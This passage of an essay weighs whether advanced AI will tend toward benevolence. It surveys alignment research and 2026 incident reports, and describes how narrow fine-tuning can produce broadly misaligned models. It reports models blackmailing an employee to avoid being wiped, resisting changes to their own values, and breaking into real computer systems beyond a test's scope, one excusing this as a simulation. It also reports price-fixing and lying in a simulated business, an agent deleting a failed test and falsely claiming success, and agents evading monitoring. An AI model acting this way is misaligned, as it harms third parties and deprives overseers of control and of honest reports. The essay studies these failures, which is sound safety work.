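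The counting argument still supports a modest conclusion. If nothing in the process that produces a machine favors benevolence, the machine would be benevolent only by extraordinary luck. An optimist therefore has to name something that favors it. Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't do that by itself. It shows that a count gives no probability of disaster, which leaves the probability of benevolence unknown too.

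### Goals that change without improving

Intelligence itself may favor some values over others. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones. This "oblique" view lies between the "diagonal" view, in which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases, and Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

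One of Taylor's reasons is that intelligent agents tend to become more consistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a coin for each trade up. After three trades they have the drink they started with and three fewer coins. A clever agent will notice this and change one of its preferences, so some inconsistent values are at least hard to sustain alongside high intelligence.

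Another reason is that goals depend on what an agent thinks the world contains. Someone who wants to please the household spirits and then stops believing in spirits has to want something else, or at least describe the goal differently. Taylor suggests that the goal of making paperclips would have the same problem, because paperclips are a natural category for a mind of roughly human intelligence but an odd one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Researchers have looked for a general way to translate old goals into a new picture of the world, but Taylor doubts that a satisfactory one exists.

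Taylor also challenges the separation between beliefs and values in the standard formula for rational choice. Suppose a machine has to decide whether to blast a quarry, and thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is inside. A second machine puts the chance at two-thirds, but gives every outcome in that case, good or bad, half as much weight. The two machines always make the same choice, because the extra probability and the reduced weight cancel out. Someone who saw only their behavior couldn't separate their beliefs from their values. Since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, Taylor thinks it probably affects values too.

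This last argument is weaker than the others, as Taylor acknowledges. An observer may be unable to separate a machine's beliefs from its values, but the machine's designers may have stored them in different places.

Taylor's most hopeful argument for benevolence concerns symmetry. People who think longer about ethics tend to notice that cases they had treated differently are alike, and adjust their values to match. Peter Singer's readers have given up meat and donated to strangers for this reason. But symmetry only extends existing concerns to similar cases. It leads someone who cares about nearby children to care about distant ones, and would lead a paperclip maximizer to care about distant paperclips as well as nearby ones. Taylor says explicitly that obliqueness doesn't imply that superintelligences will be morally good.

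Taylor's rough guess is that the line is three degrees off the diagonal, though Taylor admits it is unclear what question this answers. A reader guessed sixty degrees. If Taylor is nearly right, very intelligent machines will have similar goals, and it matters enormously what those goals are.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, predicts that among machines that compete and improve themselves, the winners will increasingly value intelligence for its own sake. A machine devoted to paperclips has to keep translating that goal into its latest picture of the world and resist changes that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that want only to become more capable don't have to do either, so they should eventually get ahead.

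How much this matters depends on the size of the disadvantage and the length of the race. Suppose one machine's resources grow by 10% a year, and those of a rival that wants to make paperclips grow by 9.9%. After a century the first machine has about 10% more resources, and after a thousand years about two and a half times as many. The rival could also put off making paperclips until it had won, and pursue knowledge just as eagerly in the meantime. The essay concedes that machines can value intelligence purely as a means, but doubts that such a motive would hold up as well under reflection and unexpected events.

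Its author thinks the strongest objection is that a machine with a stupid goal may need to win only once. If it grows fast enough to disable all its rivals, no competition remains to select against it. The author answers that staying in control of a solar system forever would require constant thought. That is surely true, but a machine can think constantly about staying in control without valuing thought for its own sake. One reader suggested instead that selection may not favor intelligence at all. Ants are very successful, and if simple programs can copy themselves using almost no resources, swarms of them might outcompete a few brilliant machines.

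Even if the essay is right about everything, its conclusion isn't reassuring for people. It argues that a superintelligence would seek to become more intelligent instead of ending up with just any goal, but this aim has no room for human welfare. A mind pursuing it can use the same atoms as one that wants paperclips. The author told a commenter that peaceful coexistence is unlikely.

Competition could even select against benevolence. Suppose a third machine joins the two growing machines in the example, but devotes a tenth of its growth to looking after people, and so grows by 9% a year. After a century the first machine is about two and a half times as big as the third, and after a thousand years it is more than 9,000 times as big. The third machine can't postpone this care the way a paperclip maximizer can postpone making paperclips, because people need food every day. Sotala and Yampolskiy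 mention a similar worry that, if many AIs compete, the ones least burdened by respect for human values may prevail.

J. Storrs Hall is more optimistic about competition. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he expects many self-improving AIs to compete, and suggests looking for traits that would survive that competition and could keep the AIs moral. Some traits like this probably exist, such as keeping agreements with others who can retaliate. It is much less clear whether any of them would protect people who can't.

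### How many places can goals settle?

Taylor disagrees with the essay on selection about where a machine's goals end up. If goals change until they become stable, as Armstrong describes, there may be only a few stable outcomes. Häggström points out that designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but would still have a choice.

A machine's chance of reaching a good end point depends on which starting goals lead there and how its own starting goal is chosen, not just on how many end points there are. Suppose there are three end points (human welfare, knowledge and the machine's own expansion) and a hundred possible starting goals. If five lead to welfare, five to knowledge and ninety to expansion, a machine with a randomly chosen starting goal has a 5% chance of becoming benevolent, rather than one in three. If its builders can identify and install one of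 the five that lead to welfare, the chance is 100%. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to a given end point its basin of attraction. Häggström concludes that in a world like this, the main task would be to find out which end points are good and make sure that a machine starts in the right basin.

The convergent morality thesis is a hopeful guess that a sizable share of possible minds, including humans, would arrive at roughly the same values if they reflected for long enough. It doesn't require moral realism, because the minds might agree even if there were no independent moral truth.

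There is some evidence among humans that intelligence tends to bring benevolence. People who think hard about ethics can often give reasons that would have persuaded their earlier selves, and even distant cultures share many moral ideas. Some agreement might extend well beyond humans. A society of beings who loved paperclips and one of beings who loved staples would probably both forbid theft among their members, because theft would hinder production.

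But both societies would ban theft only as a means to other ends. They would still disagree about what to produce, and neither ban would necessarily protect a human who owned steel. Humans may likewise agree with one another because they share a biology that machines lack, or because they grew up talking to one another. If so, the good basin might be large for minds that start out close to human ones and tiny for all others, and a machine's chance of ending up there would depend on how humanlike its builders had made it at the start.

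## "AI trained on human writing will share human values"

Language models start out far closer to human beings than a randomly chosen mind would, because they learn nearly everything they know from human writing. That writing includes books, news articles, computer code and forum arguments, and it reflects what people love, fear and disapprove of. If the models absorb human values from it, as Heylighen thinks, the good basin may be easy to reach, since training would start a machine inside it.

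The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute this claim, because it is about which minds could exist, not what a particular kind of training produces. Similarly, a newborn could grow up to speak any human language, but that is no reason to doubt that a child raised in Lisbon will speak Portuguese.

Bostrom allowed for a similar claim in his 2012 paper, which lists "predictability through inheritance" among the ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. His example is whole brain emulation, in which someone scans a human brain in fine detail and runs the copy as software. The copy might have the original person's motives, and might keep some of them even after someone enhanced it to superintelligence. But he warns that copying the brain, or later running or enhancing the copy, could easily corrupt those motives.

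Both dangers look worse for a language model than for an emulation. An emulation copies the machinery that makes a person care about things, even if nobody understands how that machinery works. A language model learns only from the writing that this machinery produces, and its developers continue training it long after that stage is over.

### Where values could enter

Developers usually build an AI assistant in stages. During *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a document, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. The resulting "base model" can continue any kind of text but has no particular role.

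Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict the worked solution to 347 × 28, a model has to know how to multiply. To predict a story, it has to know something about people. In a story that a Claude base model completed for them, Linda asks her friend and ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. A model needs some grasp of friendship and betrayal to write this, but it doesn't need to disapprove of David.

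Developers then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically conversations in which an assistant responds well. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses, and developers reward the ones they prefer or the ones that complete a task. Researchers call these later stages post-training.

A model could acquire values at any stage of training. Pretraining could teach it moral concepts and how different sorts of people tend to behave. Fine-tuning could determine which sort of person the assistant resembles. Reinforcement learning could strengthen kindness if kindness is rewarded, but it would strengthen flattery or cheating just as readily if those were rewarded more. Only pretraining exposes the model to human writing at large, and the values it acquires later depend mostly on the people who chose the examples and rewards.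 A well-behaved assistant therefore isn't automatically evidence that training on human writing gives an AI human values.

### The assistant as a character

The best case for the claim begins with how much a base model has learned about morality before anyone trains it to behave well. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy. Strengthening the pattern for a trait made a model display that trait. The pattern for evil also broke down into patterns for narrower concepts, such as insults and psychological manipulation, which responded to examples of them in pretraining text.

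Training on human writing partly answers an old worry that human welfare is too complicated a goal for anyone to specify. A programmer who had to define cruelty from scratch would probably fail. But if the model has already learned what cruelty is, its trainers have the much smaller job of getting it to avoid cruelty.

A swindler also knows what cruelty is, so the argument must still explain why a system that understands human values would care about them. Marks and colleagues offer an explanation in their "persona selection model". They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and robots. Post-training then brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. If the Assistant is kind and conscientious, the system should act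 kindly even in situations its trainers never considered, because such a character would.

Claude models have sometimes talked as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. It is hard to see why anyone would have trained a model to make such claims, but one would expect them from a system that draws on human characters.

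Other evidence comes from inside the models. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model is acting like an assistant. The Assistant sits at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human types. The same axis already exists in the base models, so post-training didn't create it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base versions and also report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

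Anthropic sums up the theory by saying that human-like behavior "appears to be the default" and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. Marks and colleagues are a little more careful. They note that researchers may find representations left over from pretraining easier to interpret than ones that arise later, in which case the evidence would lead them to overestimate how much carries over.

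Even if everything carries over, though, the theory predicts a human-like assistant, and the inheritance claim needs a benevolent one. David was human-like too.

### Villains in the library

Human writing contains plenty of cruelty and deceit, so a model that learns to predict it has to learn to simulate con men and torturers as well as nurses. Human writing also includes many alarming accounts of AI. Marks and colleagues mention the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They expect a model to draw on characters like these because it learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI.

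In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with a phrase about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", then planned how to keep the goal hidden. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded a desire for paperclips. More likely, the model had learned about paperclip maximizers from its training data. Because the prompt was leading, this doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, but it does show that AI systems now pick up the standard illustration of the orthogonality thesis from human writing.

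Betley and colleagues (2025) provide the most striking evidence that later training can bring out a bad character. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of simple coding requests, each paired with a response containing a security hole the user hadn't asked for. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but its responses on other topics also sometimes expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its responses were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Researchers call the effect "emergent misalignment".

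In a control experiment, the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code, and training on the same code didn't make the model broadly misaligned. The problem seems to have been what the code implied about whoever wrote it, rather than the code itself.

Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that fine-tuning works roughly like updating on evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model starts out 95% confident that the Assistant is honest and 5% confident that it is malicious. An honest programmer leaves a serious security hole in 1% of programs, by accident, and a malicious one does so in 50%. After a single insecure example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious becomes

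(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

and after two examples it is over 99%. Now suppose the user *asked* for a security hole, perhaps to teach a class. Honest and malicious programmers would both supply one, say 90% of the time, so the example is no evidence either way and the probability stays at 5%. Real training is messier than this, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the idea is somewhat too strong. But it predicts the result of the control correctly, which is more than most people's intuitions would have done.

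In follow-up work, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, which they called the "toxic persona", that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Amplifying it increased the misaligned behavior, and suppressing it reduced that behavior. The same pattern responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning had apparently brought out a kind of character that the model could already imitate.

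Emergent misalignment supports the idea that a model's values come from human writing, and that they come in bundles. A mind with nothing human about it would have no reason to combine sloppy code with wanting to rule the world. They go together in GPT-4o because, in the text it learned from, someone who sabotages a customer's program is more likely than other people to be malicious in other ways. But emergent misalignment also limits the inheritance claim, because some of the bundles are nasty and a narrow piece of later training was enough to select one. A developer could supply that kind of training by accident. Tice, Radmard and colleagues, whose own experiments concern an earlier stage of training, report that others have since produced emergent misalignment in realistic post-training.

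### Changing what a model reads about AI

A model can also learn how to behave from statements about behavior. In a study that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so. If models pick up habits this way, training them on gloomy writing about AI might help make them behave as that writing describes.

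*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varying only the training text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, a blocklist removed documents about AI and about sinister nonhuman characters, roughly 9% of the text. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news stories, lectures and plot summaries. These described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

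The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the goals its developers specified or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources and had matching invented documents. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had none, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

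| What the model read | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The top row is the closest thing here to a direct test of the inheritance claim, and the result isn't encouraging. A model trained on hundreds of billions of words of mostly human writing picked the misaligned option only slightly less often than the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two options.

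A failure to understand the scenarios can't be the whole explanation, even for such a small model. A model of the same size that had read the documents about good AIs made the misaligned choice in only 6% of the textbook scenarios, though it had read no documents matching them. That model may still have learned only a shallow cue, such as picking whichever option sounds more modest. Either way, ordinary text alone didn't teach the first model to choose well when it was acting as an AI.

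Removing text about AI helped, so part of the problem is what people write about AI in particular, and the rest of human writing may convey human values better. But adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues had other AI models write the good examples, about 7.5 million documents in all, instead of taking them from existing human writing. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training text shapes a model's behavior, but much weaker evidence that existing human writing will make a model good.

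The effects lasted through later training. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same post-training, which included many safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good AIs. Tice and colleagues also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behavior from pretraining. This offers some comfort to anyone who hopes inherited values will last, at least where those values are good.

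After post-training, however, the model trained with extra documents about bad AIs behaved *better* than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it, much as people more easily learn to avoid a mistake they can recognize. Bad documents could do lasting damage, but only when they were inserted into the training data in certain ways.

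Timing made only a small difference. A model trained on documents about good AIs only during the last 1% or so of base training made misaligned choices 15% of the time after post-training (without the special instruction), compared with 13% for a model trained on ten times as many such documents throughout. Developers can therefore improve an existing model cheaply. But the result supports the inheritance claim only in part, because a small amount of text at the end can outweigh much of what a model learned from the far larger body of text before it.

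Tice and colleagues also found that good pretraining didn't protect models against emergent misalignment. All of these results come from small models answering two-option questions, with a single training run for each kind of training text, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. But the gap between 45% and 9% is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic has run similar experiments on much more capable models. The experiments grew out of a fictional test in which an AI assigned to serve American interests learns from company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies, including some in Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed Kyle to save themselves.

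Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations for this behavior in *Teaching Claude Why*. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, or might have failed to cover situations like this one, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the second explanation was largely right. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, but in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. It apparently treated the unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though its good behavior were tied to the Claude character rather than to the underlying model.

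If that diagnosis is right, the model learned to blackmail from human writing, because most of what people had written about threatened AIs was thrillers.

Kutasov and colleagues made about 10,000 transcripts of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehavior across the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then made new transcripts in which the AI still turned down the temptation but also reasoned about its ethical obligations and explained why refusing was right. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

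In another set of examples, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, for instance because they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. The AI is under no threat and only gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior.

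The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the reasons in the advice, as one would hope if models can learn values from text and act on them.

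Like Tice and colleagues, they also changed the documents the model was trained on. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, and then on a generic set of conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation while a narrator described what was going on in its mind.

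To find out whether these gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on text about the constitution still did better than the others. But this was an easy test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

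*Teaching Claude Why* is the best evidence so far that values in text can govern what a model does in unfamiliar situations. Existing human writing gave the model its concepts and also, it seems, its tendency to blackmail. The improvement in its behavior came instead from new text that Anthropic designed for the purpose, most of it written by Claude.

Even after this training, models gave better answers when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. The models had learned the character's values but did not fully treat them as their own.

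### Good behavior that stays where it was taught

In a gloomier assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads work on understanding what happens inside the models and is one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, so this criticism doesn't come from an opponent of the idea.

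The two assessments are less opposed than they look. Kutasov and colleagues claim only that some training methods generalize better than others, and they also found that the most direct kind has narrow effects. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test, its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Lindsey's remark is a general judgment without percentages to compare, but it came seven months later and after a series of real incidents, which the earlier tests had not included.

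Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of these. In three cases, Claude models in cybersecurity tests got into real computer systems without authorization, after a setup error had left the models connected to the internet. In another, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for these tests. It partly blames its own security practices, but it also blames two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

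People have both faults too. An ambitious employee can convince himself that the rules don't apply this once. It isn't clear whether the models learned this behavior from human writing or from training that rewarded finishing tasks. If they learned it from the writing, then models do inherit human values, but not only the good ones. If they learned it from the rewards, then later training can weaken any good values they got from the writing.

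### What would block the claim

One objection to the inheritance claim is that the values a model learns from text may not govern what it does. The blackmail test provides some evidence for this. In its reasoning, one model noted that using Kyle's affair "could be considered blackmail" and called the matter an ethical gray area, then decided that its mission came first and blackmailed him. It had the concept of blackmail and recognized that it applied. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximize profit in a simulated business, fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations.

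In these cases, a goal outweighed moral considerations, which also happens in people with decent values. The cases would be stronger evidence against the claim if this happened nearly every time, and the much lower rates after better training suggest that it doesn't have to.

A deeper version of the worry is that the character might not control what the system does. Marks and colleagues compare two extreme views. On one, the language model is like a neutral operating system that runs the Assistant, so if the Assistant is kind, the system is too. On the other, the model is like an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop.

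In one of their experiments, they wrote a user's message that offered two tasks and let a coin flip decide between them. Heads meant an easy problem about dice, and tails meant a program to work out how to poison a city's water supply. They cut the message off just as the coin landed and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variations, the base model typically gave the two about equal probability.

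It was the user's turn to speak, not the Assistant's, yet the Assistant's preferences seem to have affected the coin flip. Something outside the Assistant's own speech was apparently influencing the story. In this case the influence was away from mass poisoning, which is somewhat reassuring. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle which view is right, and they are unsure how completely their theory explains the behavior of AI assistants.

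Another objection to the claim is that inherited values may not survive further training. Emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of the wrong training can displace them. The effect of large amounts of *ordinary* training is less certain. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level purely by reinforcement learning, with no human games, so goal-directed behavior can arise without any human character behind it. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could produce something similar in language models, but they hadn't noticed their theory working less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

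The inheritance claim has less support when rewards for results make up a larger share of a system's training. Suppose a company pretrains a model on human text and then puts ten times as much effort into rewarding it for making money. Whether the profitable habits would displace the inherited ones is an empirical question, and none of the experiments above comes close to answering it. Tice and colleagues left out the heavy reinforcement learning that leading companies now use, and Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewards good behavior.

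Finally, the values might survive training but still fail once the system became powerful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned. evhub says that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want would be a close call, and would probably pick Claude. But evhub is still very worried about future models, and the post explains why.

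The comparison with a median human shows why someone can hold both opinions. Most people have never had much power over others, and those who had a great deal, such as absolute rulers, have a poor record. A model that inherited human values perfectly would also inherit whatever in them goes wrong with unlimited power, and human writing contains few examples of people who used such power well. Bostrom's warning about enhancing an emulation applies even when the original person was thoroughly nice.

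## "More capable AI systems behave better"

AI companies release more capable models every few months, so people can test part of the tendency claim. If intelligence tends to bring benevolence, each generation of models should behave better than the last.

"Behave better" can mean at least three things. Suppose a model keeps a company's books and has orders to report a profit this quarter. It has *moral knowledge* if it can explain that backdating an invoice would be fraud. Its *conduct under conflict* is what it does when backdating an invoice is the only way to report a profit. Its *unobserved conduct* is what it does in the same situation when it believes nobody will check.

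Moral knowledge and good behavior under observation don't prove that a machine has good final goals, since a careful swindler can show both. How the machine behaves when unobserved is therefore the best evidence about its final goals, but also the hardest to measure.

### Moral knowledge and conduct

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether popular safety tests measure anything besides general capability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each of 26 chat models, all weak by the standards of late 2026. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score means safer behavior.

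| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |

Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, also have a correlation of about 82%. A good score on ETHICS therefore adds little to what an ordinary exam would show about a model. Thompson's evidence from the Defining Issues Test probably has the same weakness.

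The other two tests measure conduct, and the more capable models did worse on both. Scores on MACHIAVELLI varied little between models, and the more capable ones usually did slightly worse.

The result on sycophancy is harder to dismiss. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation among base models (−66%), which hadn't yet been trained to please users, as among chat models. So the correlation probably isn't explained just by companies rewarding chat models for responses people like, even though people like agreement. Perhaps the flattery is a by-product of skill, because a model that is better at predicting text is also better at predicting that a person will be told what they want to hear.

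Ren and colleagues list "Smarter AIs will be more moral" among "dubious" intuitive arguments. Two tests of old models' behavior show that moral knowledge can improve while behavior gets worse, but they can't refute the argument.

### What capable models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied models' stated preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

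The more capable models had more consistent preferences. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. The preferences of different models also became more alike as capability increased.

The models were all trained on much of the same human writing, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect explains the agreement. The agreement therefore needn't mean that the models were converging on the moral truth.

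Some of the preferences were also ugly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model can evidently identify the acceptable answer, since Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny favoring one country's people when asked directly.

The finding that best supports the tendency claim is that more capable models more strongly opposed outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, although there were exceptions. Models moderately favored other kinds of power, and this preference didn't change with capability.

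More capable models were also more opposed to having their own values changed. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. The more capable the model, the more it tended to dislike futures that reversed its strongest preferences. Goal-content integrity predicts this whether a machine's values are good or bad, and this resistance would make a machine with bad values harder to correct.

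These are answers to hypothetical questions, and the models gave up nothing by choosing the decent answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU scores more often chose the outcome they most preferred when answering freely, but that test also measured only what the models wrote. The study is therefore better evidence of the values models profess than of how they act under conflict.

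### Consistent failures and erratic ones

A model can also do harm without having a bad goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

Suppose two AI assistants are each supposed to spend $100 on office supplies. One always spends $120. The other spends $80 half the time and $120 the other half. Both are always off by $20, so both have an average squared error of 400. That error has two parts:

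error = bias² + variance

The assistant that always overspends has a bias of 20 and no variance. The erratic one spends the right amount on average, so its bias is zero and its variance is 400. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first assistant and 1 for the second. A competent paperclip maximizer would be like the first, because it would keep missing what people want in the same direction.

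They tested three leading models of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, usually sampling at least 30 responses to each question. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that were erratic, even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as erratic or more so, though this trend was noisy. These results don't conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more consistent, because the task in that study, choosing between two short descriptions, is easy.

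Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a bad goal. If they are right, paperclip maximizers are less of a worry. But being erratic doesn't make an AI benevolent, and the results on model size come from exam questions about science and general knowledge, where nobody's interests were at stake.

Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training behind these tasks rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve, because a more capable model learns the wrong thing more precisely.

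### The record in 2026

Companies usually publish a "system card" with each major model, describing its results on their tests. On some of these tests, newer models behave much better than older ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of reader's notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a failure rate of 0.8% for that model in one test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. In a more difficult test, Mythos Preview still acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

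A later model in the same line, Claude Mythos 5, did much worse in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had left internet access on and asked the model to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

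Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for such behavior in about 481 million of the company's own transcripts. The search found four cases of models getting into other people's systems and no other cases of similar or worse severity. Serious misbehavior was extremely rare in these transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access, but it occurred in about a fifth of the institute's runs. A model's rate of misbehavior depends so much on the situation that no single number can describe how well it behaves.

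How successive models responded after overstepping may be more informative. According to IT Brief New Zealand's summary of Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 suspected this but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest of the three, an internal research model, concluded that the system was real and stopped.

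The sequence ends as a supporter of the tendency claim would hope, but it includes only three models, and Mythos 5 seems to have used its intelligence to find an excuse.

In October 2026 the company reported some milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). On real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, Claude models had:

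- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form when they shouldn't have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic says the cases it has found of Claude taking unintended actions had minimal impact. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes the oddest one, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

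In most of these incidents, the task conflicted with a restriction and the model seems to have put the task first. But a list of incidents doesn't reveal a trend, because it leaves out how often each model could have broken a similar restriction and didn't. More capable models also have more opportunities to misbehave, since a model has to be able to find a software flaw before it can exploit one. Incidents could therefore become more common even if the models' values stayed the same.

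Outside researchers have also studied ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

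### When a model thinks it is being tested

To measure how a model behaves when unobserved, researchers have to test it without the model detecting the test. This is becoming more difficult because capable models often recognize tests.

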